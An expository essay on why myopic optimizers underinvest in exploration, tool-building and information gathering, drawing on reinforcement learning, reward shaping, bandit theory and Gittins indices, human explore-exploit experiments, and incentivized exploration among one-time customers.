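# Exploration, information gathering and investment that short-horizon optimizers neglect

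## What a short horizon is and what it leaves out

An optimizer is anything that chooses its actions to achieve some result, such as a program learning to play a video game, a farmer deciding whether to buy fertilizer, or a company picking which drug to test. Its horizon is how far into the future it considers the consequences of its actions. An optimizer with a short horizon, also called a myopic optimizer, undervalues anything that requires a sacrifice now and brings benefits beyond that horizon.

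Short-horizon optimizers are especially likely to neglect four kinds of action that give up immediate reward for a later benefit. The first is gathering information. Trying an untested option usually means giving up some reward now, and what it teaches is useful only if it informs later choices. The second is building tools, since someone making an axe collects no wood in the meantime. The third is learning a skill, which requires slow, clumsy work before the work becomes fast. The fourth is keeping options open, which means turning down a gain today to avoid making an irreversible choice before the relevant facts are known.

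Someone with a longer view can try to correct this by attaching an immediate reward to the neglected action. How well that works depends on who sets the reward and what they know. After a few definitions, a toy example with an axe will show most of the difficulty.

### Reward, episode and discount factor

The most exact vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns from numerical rewards. The agent acts in steps and receives a reward after each one. An episode is one complete attempt at a task, after which the training reward is settled and the agent starts afresh. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a long overview of the field, gives the standard way to add up the rewards that lie ahead:

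G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the reward for the present step, r₁ is the reward for the next, and γ (gamma) is the discount factor, a number from 0 to 1. At γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 that arrives fifteen steps from now is worth 0.86. At γ = 1, a delayed reward is worth as much as an immediate one, which is reasonable when the episode has a fixed length. At γ = 0, every term after the first is zero, so the agent considers only the reward of its next action and can be called a "one-step agent".

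A discount factor gives rewards gradually less weight the later they arrive, with no fixed cutoff. Murphy offers a rough conversion in which an agent with γ = 1 − 1/T behaves as if it expected to go on for about T more steps, so γ = 0.95 corresponds to about twenty steps.

### The axe

An agent has ten steps in which to gather wood. It can gather 1 unit a step by hand, or spend three steps making an axe, gathering nothing, and then gather 3 units a step. If it stops partway through making the axe, it keeps its progress. Making the axe first yields 7 × 3 = 21 units over the ten steps, compared with 10 by hand.

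Suppose the agent adds up rewards only over a window of the next few steps, and the window moves along with it. At the start, its choice depends on the size of the window like this:

| Steps counted | Wood by hand | Wood with the axe | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | by hand |
| 4 | 4 | 3 | by hand |
| 5 | 5 | 6 | axe |
| 10 | 10 | 21 | axe |

The four-step agent never starts. It faces the same comparison, 3 against 4, at the first, second and third steps, and it ends the episode with 10 units, although each choice was the best one over its four-step horizon. Looking five steps ahead more than doubles the harvest, and extending the horizon from five steps to ten adds nothing further.

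Discounting produces the same kind of switch. At γ = 0.9, the axe is worth 11.4 at the start and bare hands are worth 6.5. At γ = 0.5, the axe is worth only 0.7 and bare hands 2.0. The two break even at a γ of about 0.71, which by Murphy's conversion corresponds to an agent that expects to last three or four steps.

How far ahead a learner must look depends on the task. Laud and DeJong (2003), in *The Influence of Reward on the Speed of Reinforcement Learning*, call this distance the reward horizon: the number of decisions a learner must make before it gets accurate feedback. For the axe, it is five. The experience needed by the simple learning algorithm they analyze grows exponentially with the reward horizon, but does not grow with the total number of states in the task. People who train agents are therefore tempted to shorten the horizon.

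### Short-sighted agents, short-sighted training, early endings

"Short horizon" can describe the agent, the training or the episode, and people run these together.

An agent that cares only about the near future will gather wood by hand even if it fully understands how axes work, because the wood it could gather at step five doesn't affect its choice.

A training method may credit each action only with the reward that comes right after it. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) compares this approach, called myopic optimization, with ordinary reinforcement learning. Ordinary reinforcement learning favors the action with the highest sum of immediate reward and expected later rewards. Myopic optimization counts only the immediate reward, which is the same as setting the discount factor γ to 0. An agent trained this way may still plan more than one step ahead. *MONA* gives the example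 of language models, which are trained to predict the next fragment of text but still write coherent paragraphs.

*Open Problems with Myopia*, an essay on AI safety, makes a similar distinction between myopic training and myopic cognition, which concerns what the agent itself is trying to achieve. Its example is a button that gives +1 reward in the current episode and −10 in the next. An agent that wants only the current episode's reward presses it. Training on each episode's reward separately also favors pressing, but it cannot guarantee that the agent's goals are limited to the current episode. Even a myopic agent might not press the button, since it could pursue a goal other than reward, such as leaving the button alone.

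A far-sighted agent can also act like a short-sighted one if its episode ends too soon. In a four-step episode, the ten-step planner correctly gathers by hand, because the episode ends before any later benefit could arrive. Whether that is a fault depends on why the episode ends. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo et al., 2017) distinguishes tasks that really stop at a time limit from long tasks that designers split into short episodes to make training more convenient. In the paper's simulated hopping task, an agent that received the remaining time as an input learned to throw itself forward and fall as time ran out, to gain a little extra distance. That is the right behavior if the task ends there, but it is useless if the hopper is supposed to keep going.

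For tasks with no natural end, Pardo and colleagues recommend a correction called bootstrapping. When a time limit ends an episode, the training algorithm adds an estimate of the future reward the agent could still have earned from the last state. They tested it on a small grid with one goal worth 50 and another worth 20, a penalty of 1 for every move, and episodes of only three steps. An agent that knew the time limit went to the nearest goal if it could reach one and otherwise stood still. An agent trained with bootstrapping headed for the more rewarding goal. On the hopping task, an agent trained with bootstrapping in 200-step episodes learned to hop for at least a million steps.

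### Who does the exploring

Exploration means giving up some immediate reward to take an action that provides information. In machine learning, the term has two meanings.

Training algorithms vary an agent's actions at random. In one common method, which *Reward Shaping via Meta-Learning* (Zou, Ren and colleagues, 2019) uses to collect experience, the agent usually takes the action that currently looks best and otherwise takes a random one. If the agent has two actions, prefers gathering by hand and acts at random 10% of the time, it builds on about one step in twenty. It builds on all of its first three steps, and so makes an axe by chance, about once in 8,000 attempts.

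Whether the algorithm can learn from the accident depends on the training horizon. If it credits each action with all the rewards that follow, the lucky attempt has a return of 21 instead of the usual 10, and the algorithm can make building more likely. If it credits each action only with the next reward, the same attempt yields three zeros, and building looks as bad as before.

A trained agent can also explore on purpose, trying something early in an attempt so that it can choose better later in the same attempt. *A Tutorial on Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes a way to train for this. An outer loop runs over many tasks and improves an inner loop, which is the agent's own procedure for adapting to a new task. According to *Causal Reasoning from Meta-reinforcement Learning* (2019), the inner loop can keep learning after the developers freeze the network's weights, and it can have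 very different properties from the algorithm that trained it.

In principle, such an agent doesn't need a separate mechanism for exploration. Murphy describes how to treat the agent's beliefs as part of the state of the world and plan over how they will change as observations come in. The best plan then includes the right amount of exploration, but only if the agent plans far enough ahead to count the choices that the new knowledge improves. At γ = 0 it counts no later choices, so its plan includes no experiment that lowers the immediate reward.

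### Paying for the missing steps

An agent that gives no weight to step five needs an earlier reward to start building the axe. The four-step agent expects 3 units of wood if it builds the axe and 4 if it doesn't, so an extra reward of just over 1 for the first building step is enough to make it start. With two building steps left, its four-step window holds 0 + 0 + 3 + 3 = 6 units with the axe and 4 without, so it finishes the axe with no further reward. An extra reward of about 1 therefore yields 11 extra units of wood.

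The payer has to make the offer good for the present step only. If it stays open, the agent can gather for three steps, then start building on the fourth and collect the payment. Within its window that comes to 3 plus the payment, the same as it gets by starting now. It therefore has no reason to prefer starting now, and the same will be true at the next step.

The one-step agent needs help for longer. Each building step gives it 0 when it could get 1 by not building, so it needs an added reward of just over 1 on three consecutive steps.

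These payments came from doing the sums for one small case. A general recipe comes from work on reward shaping, the practice of adding extra reward to guide a learner. The technique began in animal training, and researchers have since used it for such things as teaching a program to ride a bicycle toward a goal. In 1999 Ng, Harada and Russell proved a theorem about it, which Zou and colleagues restate. Choose any function Φ (phi) that assigns a number, the potential, to each state. To the reward of each step, add

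γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state).

The added reward leaves the best long-run behavior unchanged for any Φ. The additions cancel along any path because the agent gains a state's potential on entering it and loses that potential on leaving. No other form of added reward that depends only on the step can guarantee, for every task, that the best behavior stays the same.

For a short-sighted agent the choice of Φ matters a great deal, and one choice is perfect. Let V* be the best achievable future return from a state, and let Q* be the best achievable return after taking a particular action there. Then, averaging over chance:

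reward + γV*(next state) = Q*(the action taken)

V*(current state) = the largest Q* of any available action

Subtracting the second line from the first shows that the shaped reward is 0 for the best action and negative for every other action, so an agent that considers only its next reward acts optimally at every step.

In the axe example, V* at the start is 21. After one building step it is still 21, so building earns 0 + 21 − 21 = 0. After one step of gathering, the best remaining plan is to make the axe, which yields 18, so gathering earns 1 + 18 − 21 = −2. Both rewards are the same at the second and third steps. With four steps left and no axe, the recipe correctly favors gathering, which earns 0, over starting an axe, which earns −1. The potential here has to change with the time remaining. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) traces this extension of the theorem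 to Devlin and Kudenko in 2012.

So an exact substitute for foresight exists, but somebody had to solve the ten-step problem to fill in the 18 and the 21. Whoever computes the reward now needs the foresight instead of the agent. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger et al., 2018) describes this as a limitation of asking people for such judgments. A user who rates actions by their long-run value must already know roughly how to do the task well, and agents that learn this way typically do not become far better at it than people. Some designers accept that limit on purpose, as in the MONA method, where a far-sighted overseer rewards a one-step learner.

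A small error in the overseer's estimates can also lead to a larger loss. Suppose the overseer always undervalues a partly built axe by 3 units and gets everything else right. At the first step, building earns −3 and gathering earns −2, so the one-step agent gathers. It does the same at every later step and finishes with 10 units, 11 fewer than it would have without the error.

Sun, Bagnell and Boots (2018) show in *Truncated Horizon Policy Search* how large the loss can be. If the estimate of V* is off by ε, a one-step agent can lose on the order of γε/(1 − γ) in some tasks. An agent that looks k steps ahead and uses the same estimate only for what lies beyond them loses at most on the order of γᵏε/(1 − γᵏ). At γ = 0.9, ignoring constant factors, the error is multiplied by 9 for the one-step agent and by about 1.4 for a five-step agent. Looking a few steps ahead therefore makes up for a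 good deal of inaccuracy in the reward, a margin that the overseer of a one-step agent doesn't have.

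## An untried slot machine: how the value of information grows with the time left

The agent in the axe example knew exactly what an axe would do. An agent that explores doesn't know what it will find, and it may find nothing useful. The standard model of exploration is the bandit problem, named after the slot machine, or "one-armed bandit". An agent repeatedly chooses among several options, called arms, whose average payoffs it doesn't know and can learn only by trying them.

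### Four plays or five

A player can choose between two slot machines. The familiar one pays 0.5 on every play. The new one has a 0.2 probability of being a machine that pays 1 on every play, and otherwise it never pays. A single play reveals which.

The first play of the new machine pays 0.2 on average, 0.3 less than the familiar machine, so trying it costs 0.3. One time in five, the new machine turns out to pay 1, and the agent earns an extra 0.5 on every later play. The other four times, the agent goes back to the familiar machine and loses nothing more. On average, the trial adds 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 to each later play. This gain is the value of information, which is what the agent can expect to earn by choosing with the observation minus what it could expect to earn by choosing without it. The value grows with the number of plays left, while the cost stays at 0.3.

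Three later plays earn back exactly 0.3, so with four plays left, trying the new machine and ignoring it both yield 2.0 on average. With five plays left, trying yields 2.6 and ignoring yields 2.5. With 100 plays left, the figures are 59.6 and 50. An agent that knew the machine's type in advance would average 60 over those 100 plays, which is 0.4 more than an agent that tries the machine at once and 10 more than one that never tries it.

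If the new machine is worth trying, it is worth trying immediately, because each play of delay loses 0.1. An agent whose moving window covers only three plays will never try it, even in a thousand plays, just as the four-step agent never started its axe.

Discounting gives a similar threshold. The later plays have a combined weight of γ + γ² + γ³ + … = γ/(1 − γ). The trial is worthwhile when 0.1 times that weight exceeds 0.3, so γ must be above 0.75. By Murphy's conversion, a γ of 0.75 corresponds to an agent that expects about four plays, the trial and three later ones, which is the same break-even number as before.

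### The general threshold

Tannira and Bettencourt (2026), in *Why wait?*, compare how biology, economics and machine learning treat decisions about delay, and they work out this example for any payoffs. Let s be the safe machine's payoff and p the prior, meaning the probability that the new machine is a good one, with p smaller than s. Trying costs s − p. It adds p(1 − s) on average to each later play. So the trial is worthwhile when

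p(1 − s) × γ/(1 − γ) > s − p.

Multiplying out and collecting the terms in s turns this into

s < p / (1 − γ + γp).

The right-hand side is the largest safe payoff that an agent should give up to try the new machine. With p = 0.2 and γ = 0.75, it is 0.2/0.4 = 0.5, as in the example. Solving the same inequality for p gives the smallest chance of success that justifies a trial.

| γ | Largest safe payoff worth leaving, if p = 0.2 | Smallest p worth a trial, if the safe machine pays 0.5 |
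|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| 0.9 | 0.71 | 0.09 |
| 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.01 |

A one-step agent, with γ = 0, compares only the immediate payoffs, 0.2 and 0.5, so it doesn't try the new machine. An agent with γ = 0.99 should try a machine that has only a 1% chance of being good. As γ approaches 1, an agent should try any machine that has some chance of being good, since one trial gives up a fixed amount of reward and the gains from a good machine continue indefinitely.

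Tannira and Bettencourt describe exploration as an investment. The agent puts in 0.3 and gets back 0.1 per play on average, a return of one third per play. At γ = 0.75 a reward must grow by a third for each step of delay to keep its present worth, so the investment exactly breaks even. They call the gap between the threshold and p the value of information, expressed as a premium on the machine's price. At γ = 0.9 the new machine's next play is worth 0.2, and the chance to learn from it is worth another 0.51.

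### The Gittins index

This threshold is a Gittins index. An arm's index is the certain payoff per play that would make an agent indifferent between taking that payoff forever and playing the arm first, with the option to switch to the certain payoff at any time.

Any rule for when to quit the arm gives a ratio, the expected discounted reward up to quitting divided by the expected discounted number of plays up to quitting. The index is also the highest ratio that any quitting rule can achieve. For the new machine, the best rule is to quit after a zero. At γ = 0.75, a good machine then yields a discounted reward of 4 over a discounted play count of 4, and a bad one yields nothing over a single play. The ratio is (0.2 × 4)/(0.2 × 4 + 0.8 × 1) = 0.5.

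In 1979 Gittins proved that, for a large class of bandit problems, an agent that always plays the arm with the highest value of this index does at least as well on average as an agent following any other rule. In these problems, the agent plays one arm at a time, forever, with a constant discount factor. An arm's condition, including what the agent believes about it, changes only when the agent plays it, and playing one arm reveals nothing about the others.

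Each arm's index depends on that arm alone, which makes the calculation more practical. Suppose there are ten arms, each with 100 possible records of wins and losses. A planner who considers them jointly faces 100¹⁰ combinations. The theorem replaces that with ten separate problems of 100 records each.

The proof depends on a constant discount factor (geometric discounting), as a small example shows. Machine A pays 10 on its first play and nothing afterwards. Machine B pays 6, then 13, then nothing. The agent knows all this. At γ = 0.9, A's index is 10 and B's is (6 + 0.9 × 13)/(1 + 0.9) = 9.3. The index rule plays A first and then B twice, for a discounted total of 25.93. Playing B twice and then A gives 25.80, so the rule is right. Suppose instead that the agent gets exactly two plays and doesn't discount. A still has the higher average, 10 against 9.5. An agent that follows the averages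 plays A and then B once, collecting 16, but playing B twice would have given 19.

Under geometric discounting, a detour to A only postpones B, which shrinks all of B's rewards by the same proportion. Under a deadline, the detour also leaves fewer plays for B. Many real problems have deadlines, and for those the index can guide choices but doesn't guarantee the best one.

The requirement that arms reveal nothing about each other also fails often. Cohen and Treetanthiploet (2022), in *Asymptotic Randomised Control with applications to bandits*, imagine 100 arms, the first of which always pays 0 but shows the player what every other arm would have paid, so playing it is a fast way to learn. Several popular algorithms never play it, because they choose an arm by how good its own payoff might be. Thompson sampling, for example, draws a random estimate of each arm's payoff from the current probability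 distribution for that payoff and plays the arm with the highest estimate.

The exploration bonus is often misread as a reward for uncertainty itself. Their other example shows that the premium in the index comes from reducing uncertainty. Suppose a machine's payoff is uncertain, but the player sees its result every time whether or not they play it. Despite the uncertainty, the player has no reason to favor the machine, because playing it teaches them nothing extra. A rule that rewards an agent for choosing whatever is uncertain therefore gets the right answer only when the agent can't learn about a machine without playing it.

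### When one observation can't change the choice

In the first example, one play of the new machine removed all uncertainty about its payoff. Payoffs are usually noisier, and noise exposes a different kind of short-sightedness that a longer horizon does not fix.

In another version of the example, the new machine has a 0.2 probability of being good. A good machine pays 1 on 80% of plays, and a bad one pays 1 on 20%. The familiar machine still pays 0.5.

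| Results so far | Chance the machine is good | Average payoff of the next play |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.20 | 0.32 |
| one win | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| two wins | 0.80 | 0.68 |

An agent that judges each observation as if it were the last one it will ever make sees no value in trying the new machine. After a loss, the machine would look worse than before, and after a win it would look only as good as the familiar one. Neither result would lead to a better choice, so the agent values the observation at zero. That value stays zero even with a million plays left, so the agent never tries the machine.

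A second observation can make the new machine worth trying. Suppose the agent plays it once, returns to the familiar machine after a loss, and plays the new one again after a win. The first play costs 0.18 on average. The second costs nothing, because after a win the two machines have the same expected payoff. With probability 0.16 the agent sees two wins and can then stay with the new machine, which is now worth 0.18 more per play than the familiar one. The average gain is therefore 0.0288 per later play, which covers the cost once there are nine plays in all. Over 100 plays the plan gains about 2.6.

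Tolpin and Shimony (2009), in *Semi-Myopic Sensing Plans for Value Optimization*, found this failure when choosing settings for industrial imaging machines. Their program could measure candidate settings before picking one, but each measurement had a cost. The usual method calculates the value of only the next measurement and stops when no single measurement is worth its cost. It almost never measured a poorly known setting, even one that was likely to prove best after enough measurements.

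They built a minimal example to show why. One item has a known value of 1. The other has an uncertain value, centered on 0 with a standard deviation of 1. The person choosing gets 0.5 for the known item, and 1 or 0 for the other depending on whether its value is above or below 1. Each measurement is noisy and subtracts about 0.0014 from the payoff. Taking one measurement lowers the expected net payoff, taking two leaves it unchanged, and taking several in a row raises it. The value gained per extra measurement rises until the third, then falls. The one-at-a-time method relies on the assumption that returns diminish from the start, so it stops before measuring becomes worthwhile.

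Tolpin and Shimony's remedy is to estimate, for each item, the value of making one measurement, two, three and so on, up to the budget, all on that item. The program measures the item with the highest estimate once, then recalculates. They call this "blinkered" because it looks far ahead in only one direction. In simulations with two items, one of them of known value, and at most five measurements, it reduced the average loss by 0.15, where the largest possible difference was 0.5. With four items and ten measurements, the reduction was 0.27. The gains varied a good deal with the noise and the measurement cost, and in a few settings there were none. Examining every possible set of measurements did only slightly better and took exponentially more computation.

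Blinkering does harm when items are related, so that measuring one gives information about its neighbors. There, a method that considered measuring several different items once each eventually overtook the blinkered one. For the imaging machines, Tolpin and Shimony report a single typical data set, in which the blinkered method found the best setting and the one-at-a-time method didn't. That is thin support for the practical claim, but the underlying point needs less support because it follows from the arithmetic.

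Cohen and Treetanthiploet identify the same weakness in a bandit algorithm called the knowledge gradient. It values one more observation by the benefit to all later plays, but leaves out what the agent could learn from further observations. It can therefore settle on the worse arm permanently. An agent needs a long horizon for both rewards and learning, but designers can give it one for rewards alone.

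### One choice left, or six

The theory predicts that people with one choice left will take the machine that looks best, because they have no use for new information, and that people with several choices left will be more willing to try the other one.

Psychologists had trouble testing this because in ordinary play people mostly choose the machine that has paid well, so they end up knowing a lot about good machines and little about poor ones. When they pick a little-known machine, they might be curious or might simply have made a mistake. Wilson, Geana and colleagues (2014) got around this problem in *Humans Use Directed and Random Exploration to Solve the Explore–Exploit Dilemma* by controlling what people knew before they chose.

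Participants played a series of games, each with a fresh pair of slot machines. Each machine's payouts varied around a fixed average, with a standard deviation of 8 points. The experimenters dictated the first four plays, which were either two on each machine or one on one machine and three on the other. The participant then had either one free choice or six.

The key comparison is at the first free choice, because until then the games with one choice left and the games with six are identical. A machine's average is known with a standard error of 8 points after one play and 4.6 points after three. So in the unequal games, players could clearly learn more from the machine they had played once.

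Wilson and colleagues found that people explored more when they had six choices left. In the unequal games, people chose the less-known machine more often, which is directed exploration, a deliberate preference for information. In the equal games, where trying either machine was equally informative, they more often chose the one with the lower average so far. This is random exploration, in which a person's choices become more variable. The researchers concluded that people use both kinds of exploration and can control them.

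Comparing six choices with one also separates exploration that responds to the horizon from a general taste for novelty, since some people like unfamiliar options and others avoid them, whatever the horizon. *The effect of atomoxetine on random and directed exploration in humans*, a later drug study that used the same task, takes each person's behavior with one choice left as a baseline and measures exploration as the change from it.

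Random exploration sometimes means choosing the machine that seems worse. This can make sense after only two plays of each machine, because the one with the lower average may easily be the better one. A person who adds some noise to their judgments will occasionally check, without having to calculate the value of checking. According to *Separating random and deterministic sources of computational noise in explore-exploit decisions*, this strategy can come close to the best possible performance if the amount of noise is right.

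Later experiments suggest that the two kinds of exploration depend on different abilities. *Temporal discounting correlates with directed exploration but not with random exploration* compared people's exploration in this task with how steeply they discount future rewards. The result fits the theory, in which impatience reduces the premium on information. *A causal role for right frontopolar cortex in directed, but not random, exploration* used magnetic stimulation on a region at the front of the brain and found an effect on directed exploration alone. Older adults show less random exploration, according to *The dynamics of explore-exploit decisions suggest a threshold mechanism for reduced random exploration in older adults*. In a review of research on humans and other animals, Wilson, Bonawitz and colleagues report that many organisms use both strategies.

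So people don't behave like one-step agents, at least in this setting. But the setting made it easier to plan ahead, because the longest horizon was six choices, players could see it, and the whole game was over in ten plays. Someone deciding whether to try a new crop or learn a new trade can't see how many choices remain.

### When the greedy choice wins

A greedy agent always plays the machine with the best average so far, so it can get stuck on a worse one. Suppose two machines pay 1 on 60% and 50% of plays, and the agent plays each once. With probability 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, the better machine loses and the worse one wins. The better machine's average is then 0, while the worse machine's average stays above 0 because it has won once. The agent therefore never plays the better machine again, and its loss grows in proportion to the length of the game. Researchers call this loss regret and define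 it as the total reward an agent misses compared with always playing the best machine.

Exploration also means giving up some immediate reward, and an agent with limited time may not recover the loss. Cohen and Treetanthiploet point out that several standard algorithms, including Thompson sampling, explore as if the game would never end, and so may still be exploring on the last play. In *The Greedy Advantage in Finite-Horizon Bandits*, Zhou, Li and Wang (2026) ask how much exploration is right for a game of known length, such as a clinical trial or a product launch.

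Their answer keeps the greedy rule but changes the record it works from. Each machine starts with α imaginary wins in β imaginary plays, so that its score is

(wins + α) / (plays + β).

Suppose α and β are both 3. A machine that lost its only play scores 3/4, though its plain average is 0. A second machine with 6 wins in 10 plays scores 9/13, or 0.69, so the agent plays the first machine again. If it loses again, its score falls to 0.6 and the agent goes back to the second machine. As real plays accumulate, the imaginary ones affect the score less.

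Zhou and colleagues show that the regret of this rule has two parts. The first is the loss from getting stuck on a worse machine, which is proportional to the length of the game and shrinks exponentially as the imaginary record grows. The second is the loss from taking longer to abandon bad machines, which rises in proportion to the imaginary record and doesn't depend on the game's length. A long game therefore calls for more optimism than a short one, and the best amount can be calculated from the number of plays.

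Below a certain game length, the best amount is zero and the plain greedy rule minimizes their estimate of regret. For two machines, their formula for that length reduces to w(1 − w)/d², where w is the better machine's win rate and d is the difference between the two rates. This gives 24 plays for machines that win 60% and 50% of the time, and 6 plays for machines that win 60% and 40%. The expression is roughly the number of plays needed to tell the machines apart, so the greedy rule is best when the game will end before the agent could learn which machine is better. These lengths are rough because the formula relies on an approximation that holds for large imaginary records.

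In longer games plain greed did very badly. Zhou and colleagues simulated games with two and five machines, drawing 100 random sets of win rates for each setting and playing each set 5,000 times. These are the average regrets for five machines with win rates drawn evenly between 1% and 99%:

| Rule | 3,000 plays | 8,000 plays |
|---|---|---|
| Plain greedy | 132 | 347 |
| Greedy, with 10% random plays | 113 | 275 |
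| Thompson sampling | 24.1 | 30.1 |
| Best standard rule tested | 19.3 | 26.0 |
| Greedy with imaginary record, set for the game's length | 17.2 | 23.3 |

Plain greedy's regret grew almost in proportion to the number of plays, as the theory predicts. The adjusted rule beat every standard algorithm in all 24 settings, by 13.5% on average, and needed at most about a hundredth of the computing time of its closest rivals. A version that used a growing guess instead of the true length of the game still won by 10.2%.

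The paper's title could mislead a reader who sees only the greedy part. At each play the agent looks only at the present scores, but those scores already include an allowance for the future. Whoever sets α has to know or guess how long the game will last, and in effect gives little-known machines a bonus that shrinks as the agent learns about them. If they set it too low, the agent gets stuck and its losses grow with every play, while setting it too high wastes plays on machines the agent should have dropped. The evidence comes from simulated machines with fixed win rates, and the advantage over the best competing method was smaller with five machines than with two.

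### When varied circumstances do the exploring

A purely greedy agent can also do well in long games if circumstances keep leading it to use every option. Bastani, Bayati and Khosravi studied this in a version of the bandit problem where each decision concerns a different person and the best option depends on that person's characteristics.

A clinic can keep learning about two treatments while giving every patient the one that currently looks better for them. This happens if patients differ in one measured characteristic, x, which ranges from −1 to 1, and each treatment's benefit is some unknown number times x. Whatever the clinic's estimates are, one treatment looks better for patients with positive x and the other for patients with negative x, so both stay in use.

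This works under a condition called covariate diversity. Roughly, it requires that however the clinic's estimates divide the patients, those in each group still differ from one another in every characteristic that matters. When this holds for two treatments whose benefits are linear in the characteristics, the regret of greedy choice grows only with the logarithm of the number of patients, which is about as slowly as it can grow under any rule.

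The condition is hard to meet. Suppose a treatment can also have a benefit that is the same for everyone. The clinic estimates treatment A's benefit at 0.6 for all patients and treatment B's at 0.4 + 0.1x. B appears to offer even the most favorable patient only 0.5, so the clinic stops using it and gets no more evidence about it. Even if B's true benefit is 0.8, the clinic will never find out. The same thing happens if all the patients are alike, however many there are. For the same reason, a stream of customers who each choose once, for themselves, can leave a better product untried.

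Bastani, Bayati and Khosravi therefore proposed a cautious version called Greedy-First. It starts with greedy choices and keeps checking whether the data on each option are varied enough to improve the estimates. If they aren't, it switches to a standard algorithm that explores on purpose. The check has to be added because the greedy rule doesn't include any test of whether its choices are producing enough information.

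## One-time customers paid to try the unknown option

A player who tries a new slot machine can use what they learn on later plays, but when a customer buys an unfamiliar camera once, what they learn benefits only the people who read their review. Each customer is therefore a one-step agent, however many customers follow, and customers as a group behave like the greedy rule, choosing whichever option currently looks best.

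### How a crowd abandons the better product

Banihashem, Hajiaghayi and colleagues worked out how often this goes wrong in *Bandit Social Learning* (2023). Their model has two products, each of which satisfies a fixed but unknown share of its buyers. Each starts with N₀ reviews, perhaps from journalists or paid testers. Customers then arrive one at a time, read all the earlier reviews, buy the product with the better average and add an honest review.

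The crowd fails completely if no customer ever buys the better product. Up to constant factors, the probability of this is at least

(1/√N₀) × e^(−C·N₀Δ²),

where Δ is the difference between the two shares of satisfied buyers and C is a constant. If Δ is below roughly 1/√N₀, the initial reviews can't reliably separate the products. The exponential factor then hardly matters, and the probability of failure is at least of order 1/√N₀. Quadrupling the number of initial reviews only halves that lower bound.

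An older argument gave a much smaller probability of failure because it relied on every initial review of the better product being negative. With ten reviews and a 60% satisfaction rate, that happens about once in 10,000 times. The proof by Banihashem and colleagues needs only two modest pieces of bad luck. First, the better product's initial average has to fall slightly below the other product's true quality, which is quite likely when the products are similar. Second, the worse product's average has to stay above a line slightly below its true quality, however many people buy it, which has a probability of order 1/√N₀.

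The theorem requires satisfaction rates that are not too close to 0% or 100%. If both rates lie between 10% and 90%, it applies when there are at least ten initial reviews, and a separate theorem covers fewer. The expected loss is at least Δ times the probability of failure times the number of customers, so it grows in proportion to their number.

Customers' attitudes to risk change the result less than one might hope. Banihashem and colleagues let each customer rate a product anywhere within a margin of √(η/n) around its average, where n is its number of reviews and η (eta) measures how far customers stray from the data. Pessimists fail about as often as unbiased customers. In general, the probability of failure can fall exponentially as η rises, but it stays above zero for any fixed η. Even a small fraction of customers who consistently overrate products with few reviews helps a great deal,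 though, because they do much of the testing for everyone else.

Letting each customer buy several times doesn't solve the problem either. Banihashem, Collina and Slivkins (2026), in *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes*, gave every customer a fixed number of consecutive choices, so that each had some reason to explore. They proved that, for every starting belief their model allows, the crowd still has a positive probability of abandoning the better option. The noisy slot machine from the previous section shows why. Someone with ten plays will try it. But a good machine loses its first play one time in five, and a loss cuts the probability that it is good from 0.2 to 0.06. Another play would then cost 0.26 on average. Even if that play showed for certain whether the machine is good, the gain over the nine remaining plays would average only 0.16, so nobody with ten plays will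 try the machine again.

### Paying for the test

*Incentivizing exploration* (Frazier, Kempe and colleagues, 2014) adds a principal, such as an online shop, that cares about all the customers and discounts future ones by a factor γ per customer. *Incentives encourage greater exploration, research finds* (Steele, 2015) gives another example of a principal, a laboratory whose volunteer birdwatchers prefer places where they know they will see many birds.

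The principal can't choose for the customers but can attach a payment to any option. Each customer then takes the option with the highest sum of expected payoff and payment. If a customer expects x from the best-looking product and y from the one the principal wants tested, the principal must pay x − y.

In the simplest slot machine example, where the new machine has a 0.2 probability of being good, the principal only needs to pay one customer 0.3 to try it. That customer's result is public, so everyone afterwards chooses correctly without payment. At γ = 0.9, the customers' total expected payoff rises from 5.0 to 5.6, which is the highest possible, and the payment is about 5% of that total.

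Other problems need many more tests. Frazier and colleagues asked what a principal can guarantee whatever the problem. Let OPT be the total discounted payoff if the principal could make every choice directly. Let b be the expected discounted payments and ρ (rho) the customers' payoff, both as shares of OPT. The principal can guarantee the pair if

√b + √(1 − ρ) > √γ.

The boundary is therefore ρ = 1 − (√γ − √b)². Han, Kempe and Qiang (2015), in *Incentivizing Exploration with Heterogeneous Value of Money*, later proved a more general trade-off and proved that no policy can improve on it in every problem. Their formula gives the same boundary when all customers value money equally.

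At γ = 0.9 and b = 0.1, the square roots are 0.949 and 0.316. The square of their difference is 0.4, so ρ = 0.6, which means that spending 10% of the optimum guarantees 60% of it.

| Budget, as a share of the optimum | Guaranteed payoff at γ = 0.9 | Share of customers paid |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | none |
| 1% | 28% | 11% |
| 10% | 60% | 33% |
| 20% | 75% | 47% |
| 40% | 90% | 67% |

The first bit of spending raises the guarantee the most. A principal who pays nothing is guaranteed only 1 − γ, which shrinks as the horizon lengthens. A longer horizon does little harm to a principal who pays, and with a 10% budget the guarantee is still 53% as γ approaches 1.

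*Risky Business* (Concialdi, 2015), a university account of the research, reports that discounts worth 20% of profit could guarantee customers 80% satisfaction. Those figures lie exactly on the boundary at γ = 0.8, which by Murphy's conversion describes a shop that looks only about five customers ahead. As γ approaches 1, the same budget guarantees 69%. The percentages measure payoff as a share of the best achievable total, not satisfaction.

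### The policy that reaches the boundary

The principal holds a lottery for each customer. In the example with a 10% budget, two customers in three get no offer and buy whatever looks best. The rest are offered enough money to make them test the product the principal has picked.

Suppose the principal counts each unit of money as two units of payoff. The average payoff per customer is (2/3)x + (1/3)y, and the average payment is (1/3)(x − y). Subtracting twice the payment from the payoff leaves y. The principal therefore nets the same amount per customer as a planner would by testing the chosen product, and the only disadvantage is that testing proceeds at a third of the speed.

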